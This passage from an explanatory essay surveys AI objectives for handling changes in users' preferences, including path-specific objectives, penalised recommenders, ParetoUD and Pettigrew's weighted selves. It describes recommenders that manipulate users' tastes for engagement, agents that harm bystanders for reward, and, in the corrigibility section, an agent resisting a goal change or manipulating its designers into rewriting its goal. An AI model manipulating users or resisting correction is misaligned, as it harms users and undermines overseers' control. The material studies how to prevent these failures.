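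Carroll and colleagues say both objectives give up on AI that helps people improve on their natural course. The loss is larger under the constrained objective. A pupil who would never have come to like maths without the tutor may still want to pass the exam, so the tutor can earn natural-shifts reward by teaching well. It gets no credit for the pleasure the pupil later takes in the subject. The constrained objective rules out good teaching altogether if it makes the pupil like maths more.

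Defenders of these objectives can answer that an AI system should not rescue people from their own development, and that failing to help someone is a lesser wrong than manipulating them. This seems right to many people for a video feed, but it is a poor defence of a therapy chatbot, whose users came to it in order to change. The change that would have happened anyway also involves manipulation, because advertisers, other platforms and bad company all contribute to it.

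### Agents with no reason to act through the user

Both objectives build on earlier technical work. The simplest precursors are Everitt and colleagues' agents that ignore future changes to their reward function, such as the one that ended up gathering diamonds in the grid world. In effect, such an agent assumes that nothing would change without it, and it makes this assumption again at every step.

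Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate part, for which they can't. A delicate state is also one that an agent can easily damage by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to write down a ranking of them. The method doesn't tell the agent to avoid affecting the delicate state or to hold it constant. It removes the agent's reason to use that state as a means to reward, as follows:

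1. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ that the agent might have taken.
2. The designer estimates how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after the default action.
3. For each action $a$ the agent could take, a simulation works out the total reward as if $Z$ developed in that same way regardless.
4. Training favours the action with the highest total.

The agent maximises $\mathcal{U}_{\pi, Z_{\bar a}, a}$, the total reward from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ later, with the user's preferences $Z$ set to the values they would have had after $\bar a$. In a causal diagram, this deletes the arrows from the agent's action to the user's preferences. No path then runs from the action through the preferences to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those preferences.

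Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path regardless of its actions, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short route, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. The researchers tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. When they also subtracted 11 for a push, this agent averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent got −1.

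Unlike natural-shifts reward, the method can remove the agent's incentive to make Charlie anxious. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, so under natural-shifts reward the agent still makes him anxious, because a higher target gets him to drink the amount his original self wanted. If Charlie's target is the delicate state, the simulated Charlie keeps aiming for two units and drinking one whatever the agent says, so frightening him has no value. The method doesn't protect Derek if encouragement gets him writing poetry before he comes to dislike it. The simulated Derek then writes poetry and still loves it, so the agent encourages the real Derek.

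The designer can do the second step in three ways: simulate the user under a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how such states usually develop, or freeze the state at its present value. The recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions uses a frozen state. Over more than one time step, no experiment can measure the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise, because an event such as reading an article would have to count as having happened when designers calculate the reward, but as not having happened when they work out the reader's preferences. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

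MONA (Farquhar et al., 2025) uses the same causal criterion, but it cuts off every causal path after the agent's current step, not just the paths through the user.

### When side effects do the damage

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being robust to unmotivated action, meaning action that isn't intended to change the state. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people live among influences that pull in many directions. But the content that most interests someone could also radicalise them, even if the system showing it had no incentive to change their beliefs. The researchers know of no way to prove that a state is stable, though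 a single counterexample proves that it isn't.

They tried the method in the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Population-based training ran for 2,000 steps, copying the most successful recommenders every 10 steps. They treated readers' interests as the delicate state but not readers' loyalty to the service, on the view that a service may win loyalty by being good.

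All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in readers' interests. They lost little accuracy, had no noticeable effect on loyalty, and added less than 15% to training time. The version with a default policy, which here meant recommending at random, did slightly better than the other two. Interests still drifted because readers in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topic. Even a recommender that always chose at random changed their interests somewhat.

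The experiment also shows why context swapping, the remedy that moves recommenders between copies of the environment, did poorly. It seemed to reduce drift at first only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and readers' interests ended up drifting further.

The simulation has this instability built in, but the result shows that an agent can pass the causal test and keep changing its users. Natural-shifts reward has the same weakness, as the example of the disillusioned clickbait reader shows.

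### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, aimed to predict, before a recommender was released, how it would change its users' preferences, and to penalise those changes during training. They reasoned that although nobody knows which shifts are good, a system that stays close to some trusted shifts should not go too far wrong.

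They used two trusted courses of preference, which they call safe shifts. In one, the user's preferences never change. In the other, they change as they would under a recommender that chose at random, a stand-in for having no recommender. For a recommender $\pi$, the training objective at each step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_t^{\text{current}} + \nu_1 V_t^{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 V_t^{\text{natural}}\right]$$

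Each $V_t$ is a value for the item the user chose at step $t$. The first term bases this value on the user's preferences under $\pi$, the second on their initial preferences, and the third on the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count, and the experiments weighted all three equally. In the 2024 paper's terminology, this is a blend of real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. The researchers describe it as hedging their bets about the value of a change in preferences.

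Their test used simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, mostly starting near 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose more predictably and were easier to engage, so a recommender optimizing for long-term engagement could increase it by shifting users' tastes toward those directions. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users when the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of how those users change.

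| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences into one narrow range. Under random recommendations, the same users' preferences would have stayed more varied and shifted in the opposite direction. With the penalty, the recommender left users' preferences much closer to both safe courses of change.

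The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by nearly 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight. The high sum in the last row is expected because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise it. The experiment shows that training can meet such a target, but the target is right only if random recommendations fairly represent natural change. The drift under random choice in the other simulation makes that doubtful.

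### Learning how people would have changed

A developer has to learn from data how preferences change. The 2022 study trains a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from what they saw and chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. Training adjusts the network's estimates until the choices they imply match the real ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it make an offer. They then draw a choice from the choice model, add the offer and the choice to the history, and repeat.

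The network was trained on 7,500 ten-step histories collected under a mixture of recommenders, with another 2,500 held back for checking. It predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics, and it roughly reproduced the drift under random recommendations. Its preference predictions held up fairly well even when the choice model was somewhat wrong. A wrong choice model also made its choice predictions less accurate, which developers can check against real users' choices. But accurate choice predictions don't confirm the preferences behind them because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, many combinations of wants and errors fit the same behaviour.

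Carroll and colleagues outline a more general procedure in their 2024 paper. The developer groups people who are in the same cognitive state, learns one reward function from each group, and estimates how people move between states from records of people over time. This requires shared dynamics, meaning that people in the same state and situation change alike. The groups must also include every cognitive state that matters, and the records must include every kind of transition. Unlike the 2022 study, the outline assumes that the developer can observe which state each person is in.

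Coverage is a particular problem for these two objectives because the developer needs records of people living without the system. Once nearly everyone uses a product, those who don't are unusual, and how they change may be a poor guide to how others would. Old records avoid that problem but describe how people used to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* raises the concern that assistants could anchor people to past preferences. An assistant that relies on old records could similarly anchor them to past patterns of change.

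The 2022 study also measured how errors in the learned model affect the results. The researchers trained long-horizon recommenders entirely on choices simulated by the model, then compared the model-based evaluation of those recommenders with the ground truth.

| Recommender | Sum, by the model | True sum | Value by natural preferences, by the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 | 1.48 | −1.83 |
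| With penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 | 4.41 | 4.43 |

The model ranks the two recommenders correctly, which the researchers take as early evidence that the method could work without direct access to preferences. Its estimates for the penalised recommender are nearly exact, but for the other it more than doubles the sum and gets the sign of the natural-preference value wrong. It makes the same sign error for an unpenalised recommender trained on the true dynamics (2.05 against −1.09). This may be because such recommenders push users into histories unlike any in the training data. The model is least reliable for the recommenders that change users most, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

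In natural-shifts reward, errors of this kind directly change the score. Suppose dieting Alice rates salad 4 and a burger −5, and the Alice who has given up rates them 1 and 5. If the model's estimate is a 50% chance that she would have given up by now without the assistant, salad scores 2.5 and the burger 0. If the estimate is 80%, salad scores 1.6 and the burger 3. The assistant switches from salad to the burger at about 69%. Asking Alice can't show which estimate is right, because she has had the assistant all along. The calculation also assumes that both versions of Alice use the same scale. If the Alice who has given up merely used numbers three times as large, the burger would win at 50% too, by 5 to 3.5.

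The constrained objective raises a different problem because it requires an exact match between two distributions that the developer can only estimate. Doing nothing is therefore the only policy certain to meet that requirement.

### A limit on influence instead of a ban

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes relaxing that demand to "bounded influence", which treats preference change as natural and limits only large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system. At each step, the developer measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. The distances may total no more than a budget $B$ over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the shift in any single step. If preferences can't be observed, the developer can compare what people would choose from one fixed set of options under each policy.

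With a small budget, Bob's feed could show him the cooking videos despite their 1% risk, and estimates of his natural development would only have to be roughly right. But somebody has to choose the size of the budget. Comparing expected preferences also loses information. If Bob's politics were a point on a line, a system with an even chance of driving him to either extreme would leave his expected position in the middle and use none of the budget.

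A budget also limits only the size of a shift, not its direction. A tutor who gets a bored pupil to love maths may use as much of the budget as a feed that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. *Constructive Alignment* focuses mainly on shifts that leave a person worse off, but a developer cannot identify those shifts by measuring distance.

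## Objectives that weigh every version of the user

A limit on the size of a preference shift does not depend on what the user thinks of the shift. A designer who would rather not judge the direction of a change could leave that to the user, consulting every version of the user to avoid favouring one. The designer can then either require all the versions to agree or average their scores.

### Requiring every version to agree

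Carroll and colleagues propose the stricter option as the last of their eight objectives. It starts from a property they call unambiguous desirability, or UD. Let $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the user in cognitive state $\theta$ scores every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

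A policy passes this condition if every reachable version of the user rates it at least as high as inaction. Inaction itself always passes, so the designer needs a further condition to get anything useful. ParetoUD selects a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

Pareto efficiency alone is not enough to protect users. Always showing Bob conspiracy theories is Pareto efficient, because any other policy is worse for influenced Bob. However, it is not unambiguously desirable, because natural Bob rates it far below inaction.

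The idea comes from game theory, where a deal satisfies "individual rationality", or a participation constraint, if nobody involved would do better by pulling out. If a seller won't accept less than 150 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than 200, any price in between meets the constraint. The analogy is imperfect because a version of Bob that the agent never brings about can't refuse a bad deal as a buyer can, so the designer has to enforce the constraint on that version's behalf.

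ParetoUD never compares one version's scores with another's. Multiplying all of natural Bob's scores by ten changes nothing, and he has no need to exaggerate. If he scored a conspiracy theory at 9 instead of −100, it would still score below the 10 he gives inaction. None of the other seven objectives guarantees unambiguous desirability, because each can lead to a policy that at least one version of the user would rate below having no system at all.

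### Taylor's career and Bob's feed

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objective with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. Their example fixes only the rankings, so the numbers here are invented:

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
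| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The cook and the teacher disagree about the best policy, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three versions of the user rank staying stuck last, so both nudges are unambiguously desirable and ParetoUD rules out inaction.

This objective does not determine which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues would break the tie arbitrarily, though they suggest that a rule from social choice theory might divide the gains more fairly. For example, the system could toss a coin to choose the career, which gives the three versions expected gains of 10, 7.5 and 7.5. Nash's rule from bargaining theory picks the policy with the largest product of gains, which is 562.5 for the coin toss and 500 for either career. Rescaling one version's scores multiplies every product by the same factor, so this rule doesn't require a common scale either. Carroll and colleagues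 briefly considered using such rules as objectives themselves, but doubted that the rules would handle influence any better than the eight objectives they compare.

In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies ParetoUD. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory 110 points below inaction, so he vetoes any policy with even a small chance of showing him one. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 a step, but he can't veto it because it is the baseline. The AI personal trainer example has the same numbers, so the trainer does nothing to get Diana to exercise. ParetoUD recommends inaction in four of Carroll and colleagues' five main examples, if showing news counts as inaction in the clickbait case.

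They see this caution as its main drawback. They add that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its makers should perhaps reconsider building it. That advice is reasonable for Bob's feed but harder to accept for a therapy chatbot, where a version of the patient who is still attached to an unhealthy habit could block the treatment.

The objective becomes more permissive when the agent has more options. In the cooking video example, natural Bob scores the videos at 15. If influenced Bob scores them at −50, both versions prefer them to inaction, so the objective allows them. Constrained real-time reward excluded the videos because they carried a small risk of leading Bob to conspiracy theories. That risk makes no difference here, because each version of Bob scores the videos and not the change of mind.

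However, each version's veto applies to the total for the whole interaction, so good steps can offset bad ones. Over 23 steps, inaction is worth 230 to natural Bob. A mixture of 22 cooking videos and one conspiracy theory is worth the same to him, since 22 × 15 − 100 = 230, so he would not veto it. The mixture is also Pareto efficient because influenced Bob prefers it to cooking videos alone. ParetoUD could therefore select a policy that shows Bob a conspiracy theory. Natural Bob would again benefit from exaggerating, because a lower score for the conspiracy theory would require more cooking videos to offset it.

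The same feature looks like a sensible compromise in Alice's case. As before, she scores a salad 4 and a burger −5 while dieting, and 1 and 5 later. Both versions of her score no dinner at 0. Burgers every night would fail because dieting Alice's total would be below 0. Over nine nights, five salads and four burgers would total 0 for dieting Alice and 25 for later Alice, compared with 9 for later Alice from nine salads.

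### Vetoes from people who need never exist

Some reachable versions of a user could arise only under policies that no decent designer would use. Suppose Taylor's assistant could dwell on stories of failure and make Taylor so afraid of change that either career would score −5. The assistant has no reason to do this, but the real Taylor stays stuck because the fearful Taylor is reachable and would veto both careers.

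A more persuasive agent can bring about more states of mind in the user, and each one is another possible veto. ParetoUD might therefore let a less persuasive assistant help Taylor but forbid a more persuasive one from giving the same help.

A designer could exclude versions of the user that only manipulation would produce, but would then have to define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues designed the objective partly to avoid specifying which influence is legitimate. A designer could also add versions that nobody can reach, such as a perfectly informed Alice. Carroll and colleagues point out that each addition makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy and Pareto efficiency easier. The choice of which versions get a veto can therefore determine what the agent does.

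### How everyone can approve of a change for the worse

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In the water-drinking example, it recommends making Charlie anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units a day instead of one. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess.

It passes because every version of Charlie prefers two units to one. Anxious Charlie is miserable, but his anxiety is part of his state of mind, so it lowers his scores for both amounts equally and doesn't change which he prefers. Yet the score Charlie gives his actual situation falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues say that unambiguous desirability guarantees no harm to any "self". But no version of Charlie compares being calm with being anxious, so this is true only in the sense that none of them, judging from within its own state of mind, would have preferred inaction.

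### Approval before and after a nudge

Philosophers found the same difficulty while working out when a government may nudge its citizens. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and Sunstein returned to the phrase in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017). Sugden (2018) argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the phrase.

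Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads the phrase as a hypothetical test, under which a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think, and freedom from irrational habits of thought. Someone who hates being steered can still object, because the test is whether they would be glad of the nudge itself rather than the choice it led to. The test also depends on what counts as irrational, which can be disputed. Experts disagree, for example, about whether it is irrational to care less about one's retired self, and the legitimacy of nudging someone into saving more for a pension may depend on the answer.

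Carroll and colleagues describe Paul and Sunstein's 2019 paper as a defence of this test, but Pettigrew says the paper raised a problem for the test involving transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change such things as their core preferences and life goals. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test is indeterminate for choices about whether to have such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

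Pettigrew's main example is someone who prefers to remain child-free but would strongly prefer being a parent after adopting a child. If the government nudged this person into adopting, they would later be glad, but only because the nudge had changed their values. Pettigrew also describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at about forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, which seems a bad reason not to wait.

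An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability a generalisation of Pettigrew's test of this kind, since it covers every reachable version of a person and a whole series of actions. But the simple form of the test, which theirs resembles, is one that Pettigrew considers and rejects. (They mention in a footnote that his own version uses a different kind of utility.) The counterexample, which he adapts from Bykvist, is an unhappy parent:

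| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After remaining child-free | 120 | 128 |

This person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so the nudge passes. But they would value their life at 12 if they adopted and at 120 if they stayed child-free. Pettigrew concludes that they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret. Charlie's case has the same structure, so this is also an objection to unambiguous desirability.

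Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) suggests, in Carroll and colleagues' summary, that a person making such a choice should consider the people they could become and how each would evaluate their own world. This approach ranks the parent's 12 below 120 and Charlie's −5 below −1. But it also ranks influenced Bob, who gives his world 100 a step, above natural Bob, who gives his 10. Carroll and colleagues object that the approach relies on the judgement of future selves, which is questionable if someone has manipulated them.

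### Taking a weighted average

Pettigrew's own solution, from his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. He argues that someone facing a choice such as whether to adopt a child is deciding on behalf of the whole group. Pettigrew wrote the book after spending a long time trying to make that decision himself, as he recounts in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*.

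Each self has local utilities, which express what that self values. The person should decide by global utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones:

$$G(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o)$$

Here $o$ is a possible course of the person's life, the sum covers the selves who exist in $o$, $u_i(o)$ is the value self $i$ gives to the whole of $o$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. The weights add to 1. Pettigrew's test for a nudge requires the person's global utilities to favour it both before and after the nudge.

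In his illustration, Pettigrew gives the current self a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼. The unhappy parent then values adopting at ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. In the first example, where the person would be a happy parent, Pettigrew supposes that the current self values child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, while the future parent values parenthood at 128. The weighted average for adopting is 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes. This is surprising because Pettigrew used this case to show that the original test was too lenient. To block the nudge, the current self would need about 97% of the weight.

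Applying the same weights to Bob and Charlie gives this comparison:

| Influence | Approval afterwards | Approval by every version | Pettigrew's weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging the future happy parent to adopt | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Nudging the future unhappy parent to adopt | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Showing Bob conspiracy theories | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
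| Making Charlie anxious | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The weighted test can protect the unhappy parent and Charlie because, unlike the other two tests, it compares the scores that different versions of a person give their lives. It therefore needs a common scale for those scores. Charlie's protection is also fragile, since his new routine averages −1.25 against −1 for inaction, and the test would allow the anxiety if his original self had more than 80% of the weight.

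### How far the weights decide the outcome

Neither Pettigrew nor Carroll and colleagues work out the average for Bob, but the calculation is short. Let natural Bob have weight $w$ and influenced Bob $1-w$, and let both score every policy. Per step, the averages are

$$\text{inaction: } 10w - 100(1-w) = 110w - 100$$

$$\text{influence: } -100w + 100(1-w) = 100 - 200w$$

Influence wins whenever $w$ is below 20/31, or about 0.65. With equal weights, the system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

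Pettigrew's rule is slightly different, because only selves who exist in a course of life help to evaluate it. If the system does nothing, influenced Bob never exists, so inaction keeps natural Bob's score of 10. Influence then scores higher only if $w$ is below 0.45.

| Weight on natural Bob | Inaction, scored by both versions | Inaction, scored by natural Bob only | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
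| 0.4 | −56 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | −45 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −34 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.7 | −23 | 10 | −40 |

At weights of 0.5 and 0.6, the result depends on whether the objective counts the scores of a Bob who never comes to exist. The weights are also meaningless unless the different Bobs' scores share a common scale. If natural Bob's scores were ten times as large, the 20/31 threshold would fall to 2/13, or about 0.15.

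Pettigrew allows people to divide the weight equally among their selves. If each step of the interaction counts as one self, natural Bob is one of $H$ selves when the system always shows conspiracy theories, so his weight is $1/H$. Equal weighting then favours influence in interactions of three or more steps, exactly as real-time reward does. Longer interactions create more selves who approve of the influence, so equal weighting favours an agent that can change the user's preferences early.

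### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew lets people set the weights themselves, within limits. Every self should normally get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent to the person choosing. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, as may a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. People may also give less weight to future selves they don't recognise themselves in.

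Anyone who wants to nudge a person must then infer the weights that person uses from their statements, their past choices and the behaviour of similar people. But many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. For these people, Pettigrew would permit a nudge only on strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour it both before and after the nudge. A government that nudged them without such evidence would be shaping its citizens' goals, which he regards as an abuse of power. He suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day could well have such power.

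The agent may be able to influence the weights too. Suppose Bob always gives ¾ of the weight to his current self. Natural Bob then scores influence at −50 and rejects it, while influenced Bob scores it at 50 and approves. Influence therefore fails Pettigrew's test, which requires approval at both times. But an agent that maximised global utility using Bob's latest weights would keep him a conspiracy theorist once he had become one.

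Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing the weights at every decision can make plans inconsistent, even if the weights are reasonable. Derek's assistant already went back and forth when it replanned from his current preferences, and averaging over his past, present and future selves may not stop this. If the current self always gets ¾ of the weight, the weighted value of life as a poet is 5 a step when Derek is ambitious and −5 when he is a poet, so he keeps taking up poetry and dropping it.

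Pettigrew responds to changing weights by arguing that a person who decides for a group must take the others' interests into account, but need not adopt the weights they would have chosen. That may justify each of Derek's decisions, but it does not stop the cycle. An AI assistant could stop it by fixing the weights at the start and carrying out the plan. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system can commit itself in a way people can't, provided the user cannot switch it off. But if the assistant fixed ambitious Derek's weights, it would keep him writing even though he hated it, as it does under initial reward.

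They also worry that weights and scores may overlap. When natural Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100 even for times when he would enjoy it, he may already have considered that future enjoyment and dismissed it. Averaging in influenced Bob's scores would then count the enjoyment twice.

L. A. Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022 and, according to Carroll and colleagues, was not convinced. She had argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Sebo and Paul (2021) explain in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that transformative experiences change what people care about in ways they cannot fully anticipate. This is a problem for any average that includes a future self, since nobody can weigh scores they cannot predict. It is also a problem for unambiguous desirability, because the designer must know how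 every reachable version of the user would score every policy. A developer with data on many people might predict Derek's life as a poet better than he could, but only if Derek resembles the people in the data. Carroll and colleagues still consider Pettigrew's framework a significant advance.

### AI systems that accept new goals

The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes using the same average inside an AI system to make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people change its goals. Goldstein's *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* gives the example of an AI system that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps this goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000. Its designers want it to make 500 staples instead. Switching is worth only 500 under its present goal, so an ordinary agent resists.

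Goldstein's agent averages each outcome's value under its present and future goals. If each staple is worth 10 under the new goal, the outcome with 500 paperclips and 500 staples is worth 500 under the present goal and 5,000 under the new one. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, which exceeds the 1,000 from keeping the present goal, so the agent accepts the change. This works only if the agent trusts people to install the promised goal and the new goal is "sweetened", so that the same effort yields more utility. In this example, each staple must be worth more than 3.

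The sweetening also gives the agent a reason to seek changes to its goal that nobody intended. It could gain by rewriting the goal so that every paperclip counts for 10, or by manipulating its designers into doing so. Pettigrew had noticed a similar problem for people. Under equal weights, the best choice can be whichever career will most change someone's values to fit it, which would be an unsettling way for Taylor to choose.

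Goldstein suggests two penalties. The first, adapted from Pettigrew's book, gives a future goal less weight the more it differs from the present one or the more extreme its values are. In the staple example, the agent is indifferent to the change if the new goal has a weight of exactly 1/9. At a lower weight it resists the change, and at a higher weight it prefers the change and may manipulate people to get it. Goldstein asks whether designers could set the weights precisely enough to keep an agent indifferent, as Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to make an agent indifferent to the use of its shutdown button. The second penalty, on effort, would discourage a long campaign of persuasion but probably not a single effective lie.

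A designer could also apply the first penalty to users, giving less weight to versions far from the current one. That would protect natural Bob, since influenced Bob's values are so different from his. But it would also give less weight to energised Diana, whose scores differ from tired Diana's by exactly as much, and to the pupil who comes to love maths after years of finding it dull.

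## Deciding which preference changes are acceptable

A penalty on distance treats energised Diana exactly like influenced Bob, and so does every other objective that uses only the numbers. Carroll and colleagues build on this to argue that even if there is one right way for a system to behave, the formal structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it.

### Two stories with the same numbers

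Apart from the labels, Diana's personal trainer and Bob's video feed are the same DR-MDP. An objective $U(\xi)$ that depends only on their structure gives matching trajectories the same value, so matching policies are optimal in both cases. Over three or more steps, maximizing real-time reward gets Diana off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while ParetoUD leaves them both alone. Many people would like a system that nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on structure can distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2022 talk by Kolodny, *AI Safety and Preference Change*, for purely philosophical arguments against real-time reward, but their own argument applies to any objective of this kind.

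The argument assumes that the trainer ought to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues adopt this judgement only for the sake of argument, and in their own table they mark leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Anyone who agrees with those marks can find an objective that leads to acceptable behaviour in both cases, because doing nothing is acceptable in both. The argument is fully persuasive only to someone who thinks that doing nothing would fail Diana.

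One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts. For example, Diana may have installed the trainer because she knew she would be tired, while Bob may never have asked for conspiracy theories, which are also false. If the designer adds consent and truthfulness to the situation $s$, the two models are no longer identical. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. They add that even perfectly learned reward functions could be identical if scores from different people have no common scale.

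The objection succeeds in principle, since a richer description can distinguish Bob from Diana. But recording that Diana consented doesn't determine how much her consent should count when she is tired and wants to be left alone. Someone still has to decide which facts make a preference change acceptable.

### Looking at how the change came about

Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The argument has three premises, which also appear in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper: values are malleable, some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

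Ammann judges the legitimacy of a preference change by the process that produced it, not by the resulting preference. In one hypothetical example, a man finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz only because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so an objection to only her case must be about how she acquired it. For Ammann, the difference is how much each person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

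A third listener becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them videos about it. Ammann finds this case mixed because nobody coerced the listener, but they never set out to like jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching.

This test can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if she chose the trainer and can switch it off. It also covers reward lock-in, because an assistant that keeps a user from outgrowing an old view prevents a legitimate change. But a designer can't apply the test to a DR-MDP without changing the model, because only the agent takes actions in it and the user's choices are included in the transition probabilities. Bob has no action in the model for closing the app, so the designer can't use it to check whether he could have closed it.

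The hardest cases are those in which people freely give up the power to change course. Ulysses did this when he had himself tied to the mast, and Alice attempted it when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests. If a preference change is legitimate only while the person remains free to back out, the assistant has to order the burger when Alice asks for it. If the change only has to begin freely, the cult's influence might count as legitimate, since the woman may have joined by choice. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, where children choose little of what shapes them.

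Judging a preference change by the process that produced it also doesn't help with preferences people had before they used the system. *Constructive Alignment* reviews arguments by feminist and critical race scholars against taking preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when inequality has shaped them. An assistant could leave such preferences unchanged and still serve the user badly.

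### Preferences about one's own preferences

When Diana is tired, she doesn't want a nudge, but she may want to be someone who enjoys exercise. This is a higher-order preference, a preference about which of one's motives should govern one's behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* credits the idea to Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. In economics, George (2001) wrote a book on the subject, *Preference Pollution: How Markets Create the Desires We Dislike*. For example, a feed that makes people want to scroll at midnight can fully satisfy that desire even though they wish they didn't have it.

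Higher-order preferences could supply a fact that the DR-MDP omits. Let $v_\theta(\theta')$ be the score that a user in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to being in state $\theta'$. Here are some invented scores:

| Who is judging | Being in the original state | Being in the changed state |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 0 | 20 |
| Energised Diana | 0 | 20 |
| Natural Bob | 20 | −50 |
| Influenced Bob | −50 | 20 |

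Both versions of Diana prefer being energised, while each version of Bob wants to stay as he is. A designer who required the user to approve the change itself beforehand could therefore allow the nudge and forbid the conspiracy theories. The same rule would protect Charlie, because calm Charlie presumably doesn't want to become anxious, even though every version of him prefers drinking two units of water to one.

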